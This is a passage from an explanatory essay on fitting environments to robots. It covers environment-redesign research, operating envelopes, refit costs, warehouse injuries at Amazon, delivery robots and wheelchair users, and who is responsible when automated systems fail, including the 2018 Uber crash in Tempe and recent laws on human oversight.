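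### Making a robot's destination obvious

Changing the environment can also help people predict what a robot will do. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) treats this as a search for the set of changes that makes behaviour easiest to interpret at the lowest cost. These can include changes to the robot as well as to the room.

*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) gives the example of a robot that starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid and is heading for either the top left or the top right corner. Both routes can begin with the same four moves upwards, so an observer may have to wait four moves to find out where the robot is going. If the designer blocks only the first upward move, the robot has to turn left or right immediately, which shows where it is going. This doesn't lengthen its route, because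 it would have had to turn at some point anyway.

The software blocks three moves so that the robot's first move reveals its exact route. Blocking four moves instead forces the robot to hide its destination for four steps. This might protect a delivery recipient's privacy, but it could equally help someone conceal what a robot is doing.

### Results in simulation

*Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who has the same goal as the robot. Its example is a robot vacuum in a living room. Removing a chair might open up a shortcut, but it might also let the vacuum into a corner where it gets stuck. A high-friction tile could stop it from slipping. The order of changes can also matter, since a docking station is useless until there is a power socket.

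They tested their software on standard planning problems with a limit of one, two or three changes. The table gives the reduction in the expected cost of completing a task.

| Planning problem | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering boxes by truck | 28% | 42% | 44% |
| Stacking blocks | 21% | 24% | 24% |
| Stacking blocks that can explode | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Driving with a risk of flat tyres | 44% | 51% | 54% |

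The first change brought most of the benefit, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid major changes to a room. But the software solved fewer problems when it could make more changes, so the columns don't cover exactly the same problems. Some changes simply lowered the probability of an accident, such as dropping a block, and someone in a real workshop would have to find a way to do that.

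Saisubramanian and Zilberstein deal with harm that a robot doesn't know it is causing. Their robot has to push a box across a room as fast as possible, and its software contains no information about rugs, so it pushes the box over one and dirties it. The designer, usually the user, watches some of its trips and rates each possible change by

value = reduction in harm − cost of the change

If dirtying a rug that covers ten squares counts as 5 units of harm, preventing it is worth 5 units. At the experiment's rates, removing the rug subtracts 0.4 units per square, or 4 in total, for a net gain of 1. Covering it with a protective sheet subtracts 0.2 per square, or 2 in total, for a net gain of 3. Unlike the slow hospital door, these changes don't affect the robot's route.

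In simulation, the designer needed to watch at most five trips to find a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's plan. Trying three varied changes out of 24 worked about as well as trying all of them. Telling the robot which of its actions were bad made no difference unless it could generalise from that feedback. Otherwise, it replaced each forbidden action with another that was just as harmful. Generalising helped, but less than changing the room.

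The advantage increased when many robots shared an environment. In tests with 10 to 300 simulated cars on a road with potholes, a single change could help all of them, whereas a person would have had to give feedback to each car separately. However, the calculation ignores passengers' lost time unless the delay exceeds a preset threshold. Below that threshold, lowering the speed limit always looks better than filling a pothole, because both prevent the bump but the lower speed limit costs 0.5 units per pothole and filling the hole costs 2.

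Their method is only for harm that isn't dangerous, so these results do not show that it could keep people safe. In their survey about a household robot, 74 per cent of the 180 respondents were willing to put down a protective sheet, and 64 per cent of those, or a little under half of all respondents, would pay $10 for it. What people say in a survey may not match what they do at home.

### Recent work

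Until recently, most researchers in this area assumed that the designer knows what they want and the robot only reacts. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let a robot learn from the changes people make to their surroundings. If a user pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm's height and its distance from several objects all change at once, so the robot can't tell which of these she cares about. In their method, the user moves an object while the robot's movement stays the same, so the robot can attribute the correction to that object. If she slides a glass of water away from the laptop, the robot can learn that the two should not be close together, which she could not express by moving the arm.

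Ngui and colleagues report that this let their software learn preferences that it could not learn from corrections to the robot alone. A robot that has learned such a preference might follow it in rooms that nobody has arranged. But it would learn the wrong preference if the user moved the glass because she was thirsty.

A designer may be able to guide a group of robots without changing the building. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes intervening on a single member of a group of learning agents. The others adapt because that member is part of their surroundings. For instance, if one hospital robot always keeps to the left of a corridor, the others have a reason to pass it on the right.

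*EnvHarness* (2026) applies environment design to software agents. An AI model designs the environment by writing code that sits between the agent and its digital surroundings. The code can block an action, much as a locked door would, or alter it before it takes effect. It can also change the action's result or what the agent observes. The goal is to train agents on harder tasks, but the tasks must remain possible, because an agent learns as little from always failing as from always succeeding. The same kind of code could presumably restrict an agent in everyday use, where the goal would be to make some tasks impossible.

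### At the edge of the envelope

An envelope protects people only while the robot stays inside it and the envelope is intact. A robot can leave the envelope, for example by driving past the end of its mapped area. Fog or a person climbing over the fence can also break the envelope while the robot operates normally.

The robot, or a sensor in the building, must first detect the limit of the conditions the robot can handle. This detection should not depend on the abilities that fail at that limit. A camera system that can't interpret a road in fog may also fail to recognise the fog, so a separate visibility sensor is safer. A geofence would not have stopped the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, because the cars were still inside their mapped area.

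The robot must then have enough room to stop. If a delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres a second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 1 metre a second every second, it covers 0.3 metres before braking and about 1.1 metres while braking. If its satellite position may be wrong by 3 metres, it has to begin stopping about 4.4 metres before the edge.

Where stopping on the spot would be dangerous, as in a motorway lane, the machine must keep enough of its sensors and brakes working to reach a safe place by itself.

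The robot can reasonably hand over to a person only after that. A driver needs several seconds to understand the situation, so a car that runs into fog has to slow down before the driver is ready, and it needs a plan in case the driver never responds. The person taking over also needs to know why the robot stopped. Someone who thinks the battery is flat, when the robot has lost track of its position, may send it in the wrong direction. Before the robot starts again by itself, someone or something has to confirm that it is back within its limits.

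Parts of the envelope can also fail, and the consequences depend on how the robot responds to a missing signal. If the current in a guide wire fails, the vehicle loses its signal and stops. If a "no entry" tag falls off a door, the robot drives in. Engineers can avoid the second problem by having the robot enter only where it finds an "entry allowed" tag. But if a central transmitter gives permission, a single fault can stop every robot in the building, much as the dark traffic signals in San Francisco left many robotaxis waiting in the road. The robots then need enough independence to clear the corridors before they stop.

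## What does it cost to fit the world to robots, and who pays?

Somebody has to pay for and maintain the tags, sensors and slow doors that guide a robot. These changes can also burden people who never agreed to them, such as a pedestrian who loses a footpath or a warehouse worker who has to keep pace with the machines.

### When a refit pays for itself

Suppose a robot can't call a lift, so it has to ask a person to press the button. Each request takes $2 worth of somebody's time, and connecting the lift to the robot costs $20,000. The connection pays for itself after 10,000 requests.

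How long that takes depends on how often robots use the lift. It takes 20 days for a warehouse fleet that makes 500 requests a day, and just over nine years for a single household robot in a block of flats making three requests a day.

Upkeep widens the gap. The number of days until the refit pays for itself is

cost of the refit / (requests per day × saving per request − upkeep per day)

If upkeep is $5 a day, the warehouse still saves $995 a day and recovers its money in about 20 days. The household robot's saving falls from $6 a day to $1, so its owner would need 20,000 days, or about 55 years, and 60,000 avoided requests to recover the money. If the robot avoided only two requests a day, the saving would never cover the upkeep. Cheap changes can still make sense in a home, since a $30 lever handle that needs no upkeep pays for itself after 15 avoided requests.

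The refit also has to pay for itself before robots improve enough to do without it. Stationary obstacles, for example, once caused most of the requests for help from Motional's cars, but the cars have since become better at getting around them. Money spent in 2022 on keeping such obstacles out of the cars' way would probably have lost most of its benefit within four years.

Warehouses have another advantage: the company that pays for the changes usually gets the savings. On a street, the savings can go to others. Suppose a $20,000 improvement would save each of four delivery companies $6,000. The total saving of $24,000 would justify the work, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $14,000 while its competitors benefited for free. The city could pay and recover the money through fees. A digital map avoids this problem because the company that makes it can keep it to itself, which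 may be one reason robotaxi companies have mapped streets rather than changed them.

The owner of a building that receives robots from several makers has a similar problem. If five makers each need their own connection to the lift, the owner pays $100,000 for what a common standard might provide for $20,000.

These sums include only requests for help. A refit could be worthwhile much sooner if it also prevents accidents, or might never be worthwhile if it slows everyone else down.

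### Upkeep and other limits

Upkeep in Amazon's warehouses can include sending a person in among the robots. Fortune (2019) describes a worker whose job was to pick up fallen toys or clear traffic jams behind a chain-link fence, where wheeled robots carried shelves. She wore a belt that made the nearest robots stop and others slow down or change their routes. She found it "a little nerve-racking at first" to hear robots she couldn't see.

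Amazon says its automated centres usually need 30 per cent more maintenance and engineering staff, according to iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas*. The company cites this as evidence that robots create skilled jobs. The extra staff are also a running cost, although a warehouse can spread it over very many deliveries.

An envelope also limits where a robot is useful. A robot that navigates by stickers on a warehouse floor can't find its way around the car park. This hardly matters for a machine that does its whole job in one place, such as a dishwasher, but it matters a great deal for a delivery robot. A delivery robot could follow cues where they exist and ask a remote worker for help elsewhere, but its owner would then have to pay for both the cues and the worker.

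Cues can also be missing, as when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark, or wrong, and someone could forge one to send a robot where it should not go. A robot would sometimes misread the scene without cues too, and it can check each cue against its own sensors. But the more it has to check, the less work the envelope saves.

### Faster work in Amazon's warehouses

Floridi worried that technologies might "constrain us to adjust to them", because adjusting could be the best or only way to make things work. This has already happened to some people who work with robots. Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon's robots have spared some warehouse staff miles of walking a day, but that targets for picking and stowing items have sometimes risen.

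Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran's *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (2024) found 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more non-severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its conventional ones. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), severe injuries, such as broken bones, made people miss work, while non-severe ones, such as sprains and strains, often led to lighter duties instead.

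Whether this means more injuries overall depends on the initial mix of severe and non-severe injuries. If a conventional warehouse had four of each per 100 workers, the same percentages would give a robotic one 2.4 severe and about 7.1 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 8 to about 9.5. That total gives severe and non-severe injuries equal weight.

Burtch and colleagues attribute the increase in non-severe injuries at least partly to faster work. They also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported picking targets two to three times as high as at other sites. As IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) points out, nobody has independently verified these posts. The injury records are from 2016–2019, so they may not apply well to newer robots.

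Another comparison appears to contradict the fall in severe injuries. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54 per cent more than at the company's other sites, according to a report quoted by OnLabor. Both findings could be right if the coalition counts injuries that put people on lighter duties as "serious", since Burtch and colleagues count these as non-severe.

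The strongest evidence that the pace was too high comes from Amazon's own research. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), describes an internal study of people who pick items in robotic warehouses. The study recommended a limit of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift to protect their lower backs. Pickers averaged 2,398, and could exceed 3,000 at some sites. The study also proposed software that would give people a compulsory break if they worked too fast. Amazon did not adopt the limit, and told the committee that the software had been unable to enforce it.

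The size of the benefit is less certain. The study estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of injuries to muscles, nerves and tendons by 19.1 per cent. Going from 2,398 items to 1,940 is also a reduction of 19.1 per cent, so the estimate may assume that risk falls in proportion to the number of items. The study also found that every extra 100 items raised the risk by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. If that is a relative increase, the limit would reduce the risk by only about 3 or 4 per cent.

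Amazon has rejected the committee's claim that injuries rise with speed. It says that between 2019 and 2025 its worldwide rate of recordable injuries fell by 43 per cent and its rate of injuries causing lost time fell by 70 per cent. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) still puts Amazon's rate of serious injuries in 2024 at nearly twice that of other warehouse companies. Amazon could have improved this much and still have a higher injury rate than its competitors. Neither set of figures separates robotic warehouses from conventional ones, so they don't show what the robots contributed.

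The best reply to the objection is that managers set the targets, so Amazon could keep the robots that save people from walking and ask for fewer items an hour. George Mason University recommends setting realistic targets and rotating workers between tasks. But the robots would take longer to pay for themselves if picking were slower, so Amazon has a reason to prefer the faster pace.

### Comfortable surroundings

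Floridi responds to his own worry by recommending foresight. If designers imagine what a technology will require of people, they can choose a version that requires less. He thinks people can tolerate some awkward adaptations when these don't matter much, or while they wait for a better design.

Corriero (2021), in *The Place of Human Beings in the Infosphere*, develops the worry with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's distinction between an environment, which an animal lives in and has to respond to, and a world, which people can rebuild. Corriero fears that people could make their digital surroundings so comfortable that they only react to what is around them and no longer notice that things could be different. He supports what Floridi calls "infraethics", in which the surroundings encourage good conduct but leave people free to choose.

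Corriero writes about information technology in general, but the idea also applies to buildings. A lift that robots can call by radio and people can still call with a button takes no options away from anyone. If the owner removed the buttons and made visitors use an app, people would have to adapt to a system that suits machines.

His account fits the warehouse less well. A picker with a target of 350 items an hour is probably not comfortable enough to overlook her surroundings. She knows they could be different but has no power to change them.

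### Roads for driverless cars

Robbins accepts envelopment in general but warns that an envelope can be unethical. For example, he imagines a road for driverless cars that would shut out everyone else.

Motorways already exclude pedestrians and cyclists, and most people accept this because there are other ways to get about. People therefore have a much stronger case for objecting to the closure of a town's high street or its only bridge than to setting aside one lane of a motorway for robots.

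Robbins also worries that as more money went into roads for driverless cars, people who could not afford such a car would have to drive on crumbling roads. Charging the owners of driverless cars for the new roads would avoid taking money from everyone else, but it would also make the cars more expensive, so even fewer people could use those roads. Public money would be easier to justify if the roads carried driverless buses that anyone could ride.

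In his last, more extreme example, machines might come to rely on sensors implanted in people, and so be unable to detect anyone who refused an implant to protect their privacy. Engineers can avoid much of this by choosing sensors that detect a person without identifying them, such as a beam of light across a doorway. They can also make sure a robot never treats a missing signal as proof that nobody is there.

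All of this is a thought experiment, and Waymo's fleet has grown to thousands of cars without such roads. Robbins thinks people should find out what envelope a machine needs before letting it into society, so that they can still decide it isn't worth having.

### Pavement robots and wheelchair users

Wheeled delivery robots have trouble with kerbs, so they rely on ramps that cities built for people. In *Lessons From My Standoff With an Autonomous Sidewalk Robot* (Ackerman, 2019), a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair recalls how disability activists campaigned for such ramps in Berkeley in the 1970s. The United States did not guarantee ramps and similar changes nationwide until the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

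In October 2019, Ackerman was crossing a four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh when she found a Starship Technologies robot stopped on the ramp at the other side. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She got off the road by driving up the kerb beside the ramp, which was painful and could have left her stuck halfway.

On 13 September 2025, Mark Chaney-Gay, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood and trying to overtake a Serve Robotics robot when it cut across him and braked, and the two collided. He wasn't hurt, but said he would have fallen if he had been on crutches. Serve told CBS News (*West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision*, 2025) that the system meant to predict pedestrians' movements and give way to them had done the opposite. The robot then came to a full stop, which the company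 described as its fail-safe state.

When a delivery robot stops on the only ramp, it endangers wheelchair users, even though stopping is usually safe for the robot and its cargo. A delivery company could reduce this danger by programming its robots never to wait on a ramp, or to cross only when the far side is clear.

Two incidents can't show how common such problems are. In *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, the official who manages Santa Monica's programme of 50 to 100 robots told Tu that complaints were infrequent. But people who step aside for a robot may not complain, and even rare problems can be serious for someone stuck in the road.

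### Changes that help people too

Robots and wheelchair users also have some needs in common. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* lists broken pavements, which obstruct wheelchairs too, among the things that make robots stall.

In Venice, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles, the delivery company Coco found that missing ramps kept its robots, and people with wheelchairs or pushchairs, from reaching some blocks. Its route-planning software identified three places on Abbot Kinney Boulevard where a new ramp would open up the whole area. Coco approached the local council office, and the city added the ramps.

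In another project, in Helsinki, Coco is working with Swarco, a traffic light company, on robots that count the people waiting at a crossing. If enough people are waiting, the robot can request a longer crossing signal for everyone.

Tu reports that West Hollywood requires Serve and Coco to give the city $4 of advertising revenue per robot per day. The money goes into a fund for accessibility improvements, along with programme fees and fines for breaking accessibility rules or leaving permitted areas. The city expects to raise $40,000 to $80,000 a year. A robot that operated every day would contribute $1,460 a year in advertising revenue, so without fees or fines, the city would need about 27 to 55 such robots to raise that much.

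These examples are encouraging but small. Robot.com, another delivery company, recorded about 35,000 pieces of information about pavements in and around Washington, D.C., in a year. Yet Tu found that, apart from the three ramps in Venice, cities did not appear to be using such data to improve access. More data is of little use to a city that already knows of more broken pavements than it can afford to repair.

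Robots' routes may also determine which repairs come first. Delivery robots go where people order food, but a missing ramp outside a clinic may matter more to wheelchair users than one on a street full of restaurants. A city could avoid this by charging for the robots' routes and letting disabled residents help decide where to spend the money.

### Who gets a say?

In a warehouse, the company decides. Workers can complain, organise or leave, but the pickers in Amazon's study could not impose the limit the company's own researchers recommended.

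On pavements, state governments often make the decision. More than 20 American states class delivery robots as pedestrians, according to Engadget, including Pennsylvania, where robots must give way to people on foot and drivers must give way to robots at crossings. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, learned of the law after police in Philadelphia arrested her on 14 October for refusing to let an Uber Eats robot pass. She told CNN she had been "under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did", as Hindustan Times reports in *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. Her reasons for blocking robots include lost delivery jobs, danger to pedestrians and the onboard cameras.

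Local governments have sometimes learned about the robots only after they appeared, as in Glendale, California, where councillors did not know at first which company had supplied them. "No one asked us for permission," councillor Ardy Kassakhian says in MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. Glendale is considering a temporary ban. Toronto has kept robots off its pavements since 2021. Two small areas of Chicago have banned them, and about 4,400 people have signed a petition to suspend them across the city.

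A company that wants to close a road or install sensors normally needs the landowner's permission, which gives other people a chance to object. A robot that can use existing pavements needs no construction, so it may arrive before anyone has discussed it. West Hollywood's contract restores some of that control, because companies must accept the city's fees and penalties to operate there.

A public vote might not protect the people most affected. Wheelchair users are a minority, and a majority who enjoyed cheap deliveries could outvote them. Coggins and Steinert describe the same tyranny of the majority in robots' social norms. Starship and the university spent hours talking to Ackerman, but only after she had got stuck in the road and complained publicly. The robots were back four days later, with more human supervision.

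A minimum standard could protect wheelchair users regardless of how the majority voted. David Rodriguez, a co-founder of Robot.com, told Tu that robots should stay off any pavement too narrow for them to pass someone in a wheelchair. He declined to give a minimum width, so a city that wanted to enforce his rule would have to choose one.

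## Who is responsible when a shared or guided decision goes wrong?

When a delivery robot cut across Mark Chaney-Gay's mobility scooter in West Hollywood, the robot's maker said that software meant to make it give way had done the opposite. Even with that explanation, responsibility could lie with the engineers who wrote the software, the company that sent the robot out, a remote worker supervising it, or the city that let it use the pavement.

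### The responsibility gap

People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that this no longer works for machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot predict, even in principle, what the machines will do later. He thought it wrong to hold people responsible for behaviour they could not predict. He also considered it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he expected a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not fill.

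One reply is that people can be responsible for relying on something unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, mention someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. He can't predict the result, but he is still responsible for it because he chose to use the coin. A company that deploys a robot whose behavior it can't predict has made a similar choice.

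This works less well when everyone has taken reasonable care and the robot still hurts somebody. The company or its insurer can pay for a broken leg even if nobody deserves blame. But the injured person may also want an explanation and an assurance that someone will prevent it from happening again.

In practice, sharing control between people and robots makes it harder to say who is accountable, even though keeping a person involved seems to solve the problem. For example, if a nurse approves a robot's route and the robot knocks over a patient, the hospital can ask her why she approved it. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* describes the appeal of keeping a human in the loop, which reassures people that human judgement can always overrule the machine.

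### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for people who absorb blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She developed the idea by studying several well-known accidents and their media coverage. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the nearest human operator may take most of the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology's reputation. This can be intentional or unintentional.

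Suppose a remote worker has five seconds to approve a robot's path, and a blurred camera image hides a child. If the robot hits the child, the company can truthfully report that a human approved the path. But the company also chose the camera, the time limit and the number of robots per worker. Whether the worker deserves blame depends on what she could see, how long she had, and what she could have done differently.

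### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no pedestrian crossing. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

Uber had designed the system to drive by itself only on routes the company had already mapped. Vasquez had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving.

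The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
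| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency, but held back its brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel |

Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it did not use her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

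Uber had added the one-second pause because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It was relying on Vasquez to brake, but the system gave no warning during that second, in which the car travelled about 19 metres. After the pause, the system was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. It was too late for that, so the system did not brake hard even to make the impact less severe.

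She had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up only about one second before it. During the trip, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone was there, and records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she was instead looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

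The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez therefore had much more control over the outcome than the remote worker with the blurred image.

### What Uber had taken away

Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before hitting her in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

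About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped sending a second employee in each car to record unusual events while the driver watched the road. Uber argued that the tablet made recording simple enough for one person, and the change let it run more cars. But the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice a hazard or tell her to put her phone away.

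Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 drivers who had broken its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber also had no safety department for its self-driving tests, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

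Uber trained its drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies that stood in for jaywalkers. Vasquez and other drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Uber therefore knew about jaywalking, but its software made no allowance for it.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers, and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly while drugs impaired her judgement.

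An attentive driver, Volvo's own brakes, or the software Uber was using six months later would probably have prevented the crash. In Uber's simulation, that software started braking more than four seconds before impact. Since any of these might have saved Herzberg, calling Vasquez's inattention the main cause is partly a judgement about whose failure was most serious.

### Who was prosecuted?

Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. To avoid a conflict of interest, it passed the case to Yavapai County, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019). The Yavapai prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019) reports. She recommended that the Tempe police investigate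 Vasquez further, according to Shepardson and Somerville's *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (2019).

Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019), and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests in the state.

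At the sentencing, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her job also involved a tablet, although the data show that she wasn't using it before the crash. Her lawyer argued that an accident was bound to happen once Uber left one person alone in the car.

Both arguments have some force. If Vasquez really was watching television, she did more than let her mind wander, and excusing her would give other safety drivers less reason to pay attention. But the NTSB describes people as very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures, and Uber's emergency plan depended on one person doing that. Elish's objection applies to the outcome, in which an employee got a criminal conviction while the company that designed her job paid a settlement and changed its procedures.

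### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published their paper less than three weeks before the crash. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and also apply it to driverless cars. They think a person who simply presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but not in control. For control to be meaningful, a system must meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

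Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts, and would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow. It was tracking the snow instead of the animal, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

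Uber's system seems not to have met this condition. Drivers have a reason to slow down for someone in the road whether or not she is at a crosswalk, but the system did not respond to Herzberg as a person crossing.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both can understand what it can do and recognizes that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that military commanders are responsible for it. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody is in a position to prevent a mistake, even though everyone may mean well.

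Something similar may have happened at Uber. Its engineers knew the system would hold back braking in an emergency, but the NTSB found that the company did not properly recognise how likely a driver was to stop paying attention. Vasquez knew she was supposed to intervene, but could not change the software or bring back the second employee.

It can be hard to decide which reasons are relevant. Uber's wish to avoid false alarms was also a human reason, and the software closely reflected it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about which reasons matter. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. Their conditions help identify someone who can answer for a system, but people still need other standards to judge whether that person acted well.

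### Can an environment provide control with nobody in the loop?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control doesn't require a person to be present when the system acts. They suggest that a car that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under such control if it had a separate lane where it never encountered them.

The slow door that keeps a hospital robot out of a ward is a harder test. The hospital chose it to protect patients' privacy, so the arrangement as a whole responds to that reason even though the robot does not. If the hospital later moves the patients into rooms along the service corridor, the old route through the ward would better protect their privacy, but the robot would keep using the corridor until someone changed the doors. A nurse who approved each trip would probably notice the problem on the first day.

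The door can also fail the tracing condition. Suppose the manager who had it fitted leaves, and a technician who doesn't know the door is slow on purpose speeds it up. The robot starts going through the ward again, although nobody decided that it should. The hospital can guard against this by recording the door's purpose, putting a named person in charge of it, and having that person check it whenever the building's use changes.

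An arranged environment can therefore meet both conditions without a person in the loop, provided the relevant reasons change slowly and someone is responsible for keeping the arrangement up to date. It can't respond to reasons that change from one trip to the next, such as whether a patient wants to be left alone this afternoon, so the robot or a member of staff has to ask her.

Before the crash, Uber's system worked only on mapped routes at up to 45 miles per hour, and the company's rules prohibited testing in heavy rain or snow. But these limits did not keep pedestrians out of the car's way. Three months after the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in a day on a 500-foot stretch of the road, although a nearby concert may have raised the number. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and drove no faster than 25 miles per hour, a speed at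 which a car has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45.

### What the law requires

Legislators have started to decide in advance who must supervise robots and who is responsible for them. Much of this law was not yet in effect in October 2026.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Arrangement it assumes | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | A person oversees the system and can intervene | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
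| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers | A mobile machine protects people by itself or behind guards, with a remote supervisor | Applies from January 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company behind the self-driving system, and licensed operators | Nobody has to watch the road while the car drives itself | Passed, with the full system planned for late 2027 |
| California's vehicle rules | The manufacturer | A car drives itself and can get help from remote staff | Partly in force, with the rules for remote drivers due in July 2028 |

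Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight must suit the risk, so a person need not approve every action.

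This answers part of Elish's objection, because the maker and the employer must give the overseer a job she can do. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The EU postponed these duties in July, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Cars come under separate EU vehicle rules, and the rules for other robots depend on what they are and what they do.

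The EU Machinery Regulation covers autonomous mobile machines such as warehouse vehicles. If a machine needs a supervisory function, a remote supervisor must receive information from it and be able to stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run when this function is off. It must also work in an enclosed area with guards or other protective devices, detect people and obstacles by itself, or do both. The supervisor is therefore an additional safeguard, whereas Uber's car relied mainly on its driver in an emergency.

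The UK Act is unusual in protecting the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge. When an authorised car is driving itself, that person is generally not guilty of an offence because of how it drives. They must take over if the car signals them to, but only after it has given them time. The company behind the system is responsible for keeping it safe. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The company and the operator can also commit a crime by withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false safety information.

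This protection would not have helped Vasquez. Under the Act, a car doesn't count as driving itself if someone is watching it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a safety driver still has a driver's liability. This makes responsibility clear, but it leaves safety drivers exposed to the treatment Elish describes.

In the United States, states make most of the rules on who is responsible for a driverless car. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. If this rule had applied in Austin, where a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote agent gave a wrong answer, police could have sent the notice to Waymo. The agent might still have lost her job, but Waymo could not have avoided the notice by blaming her.

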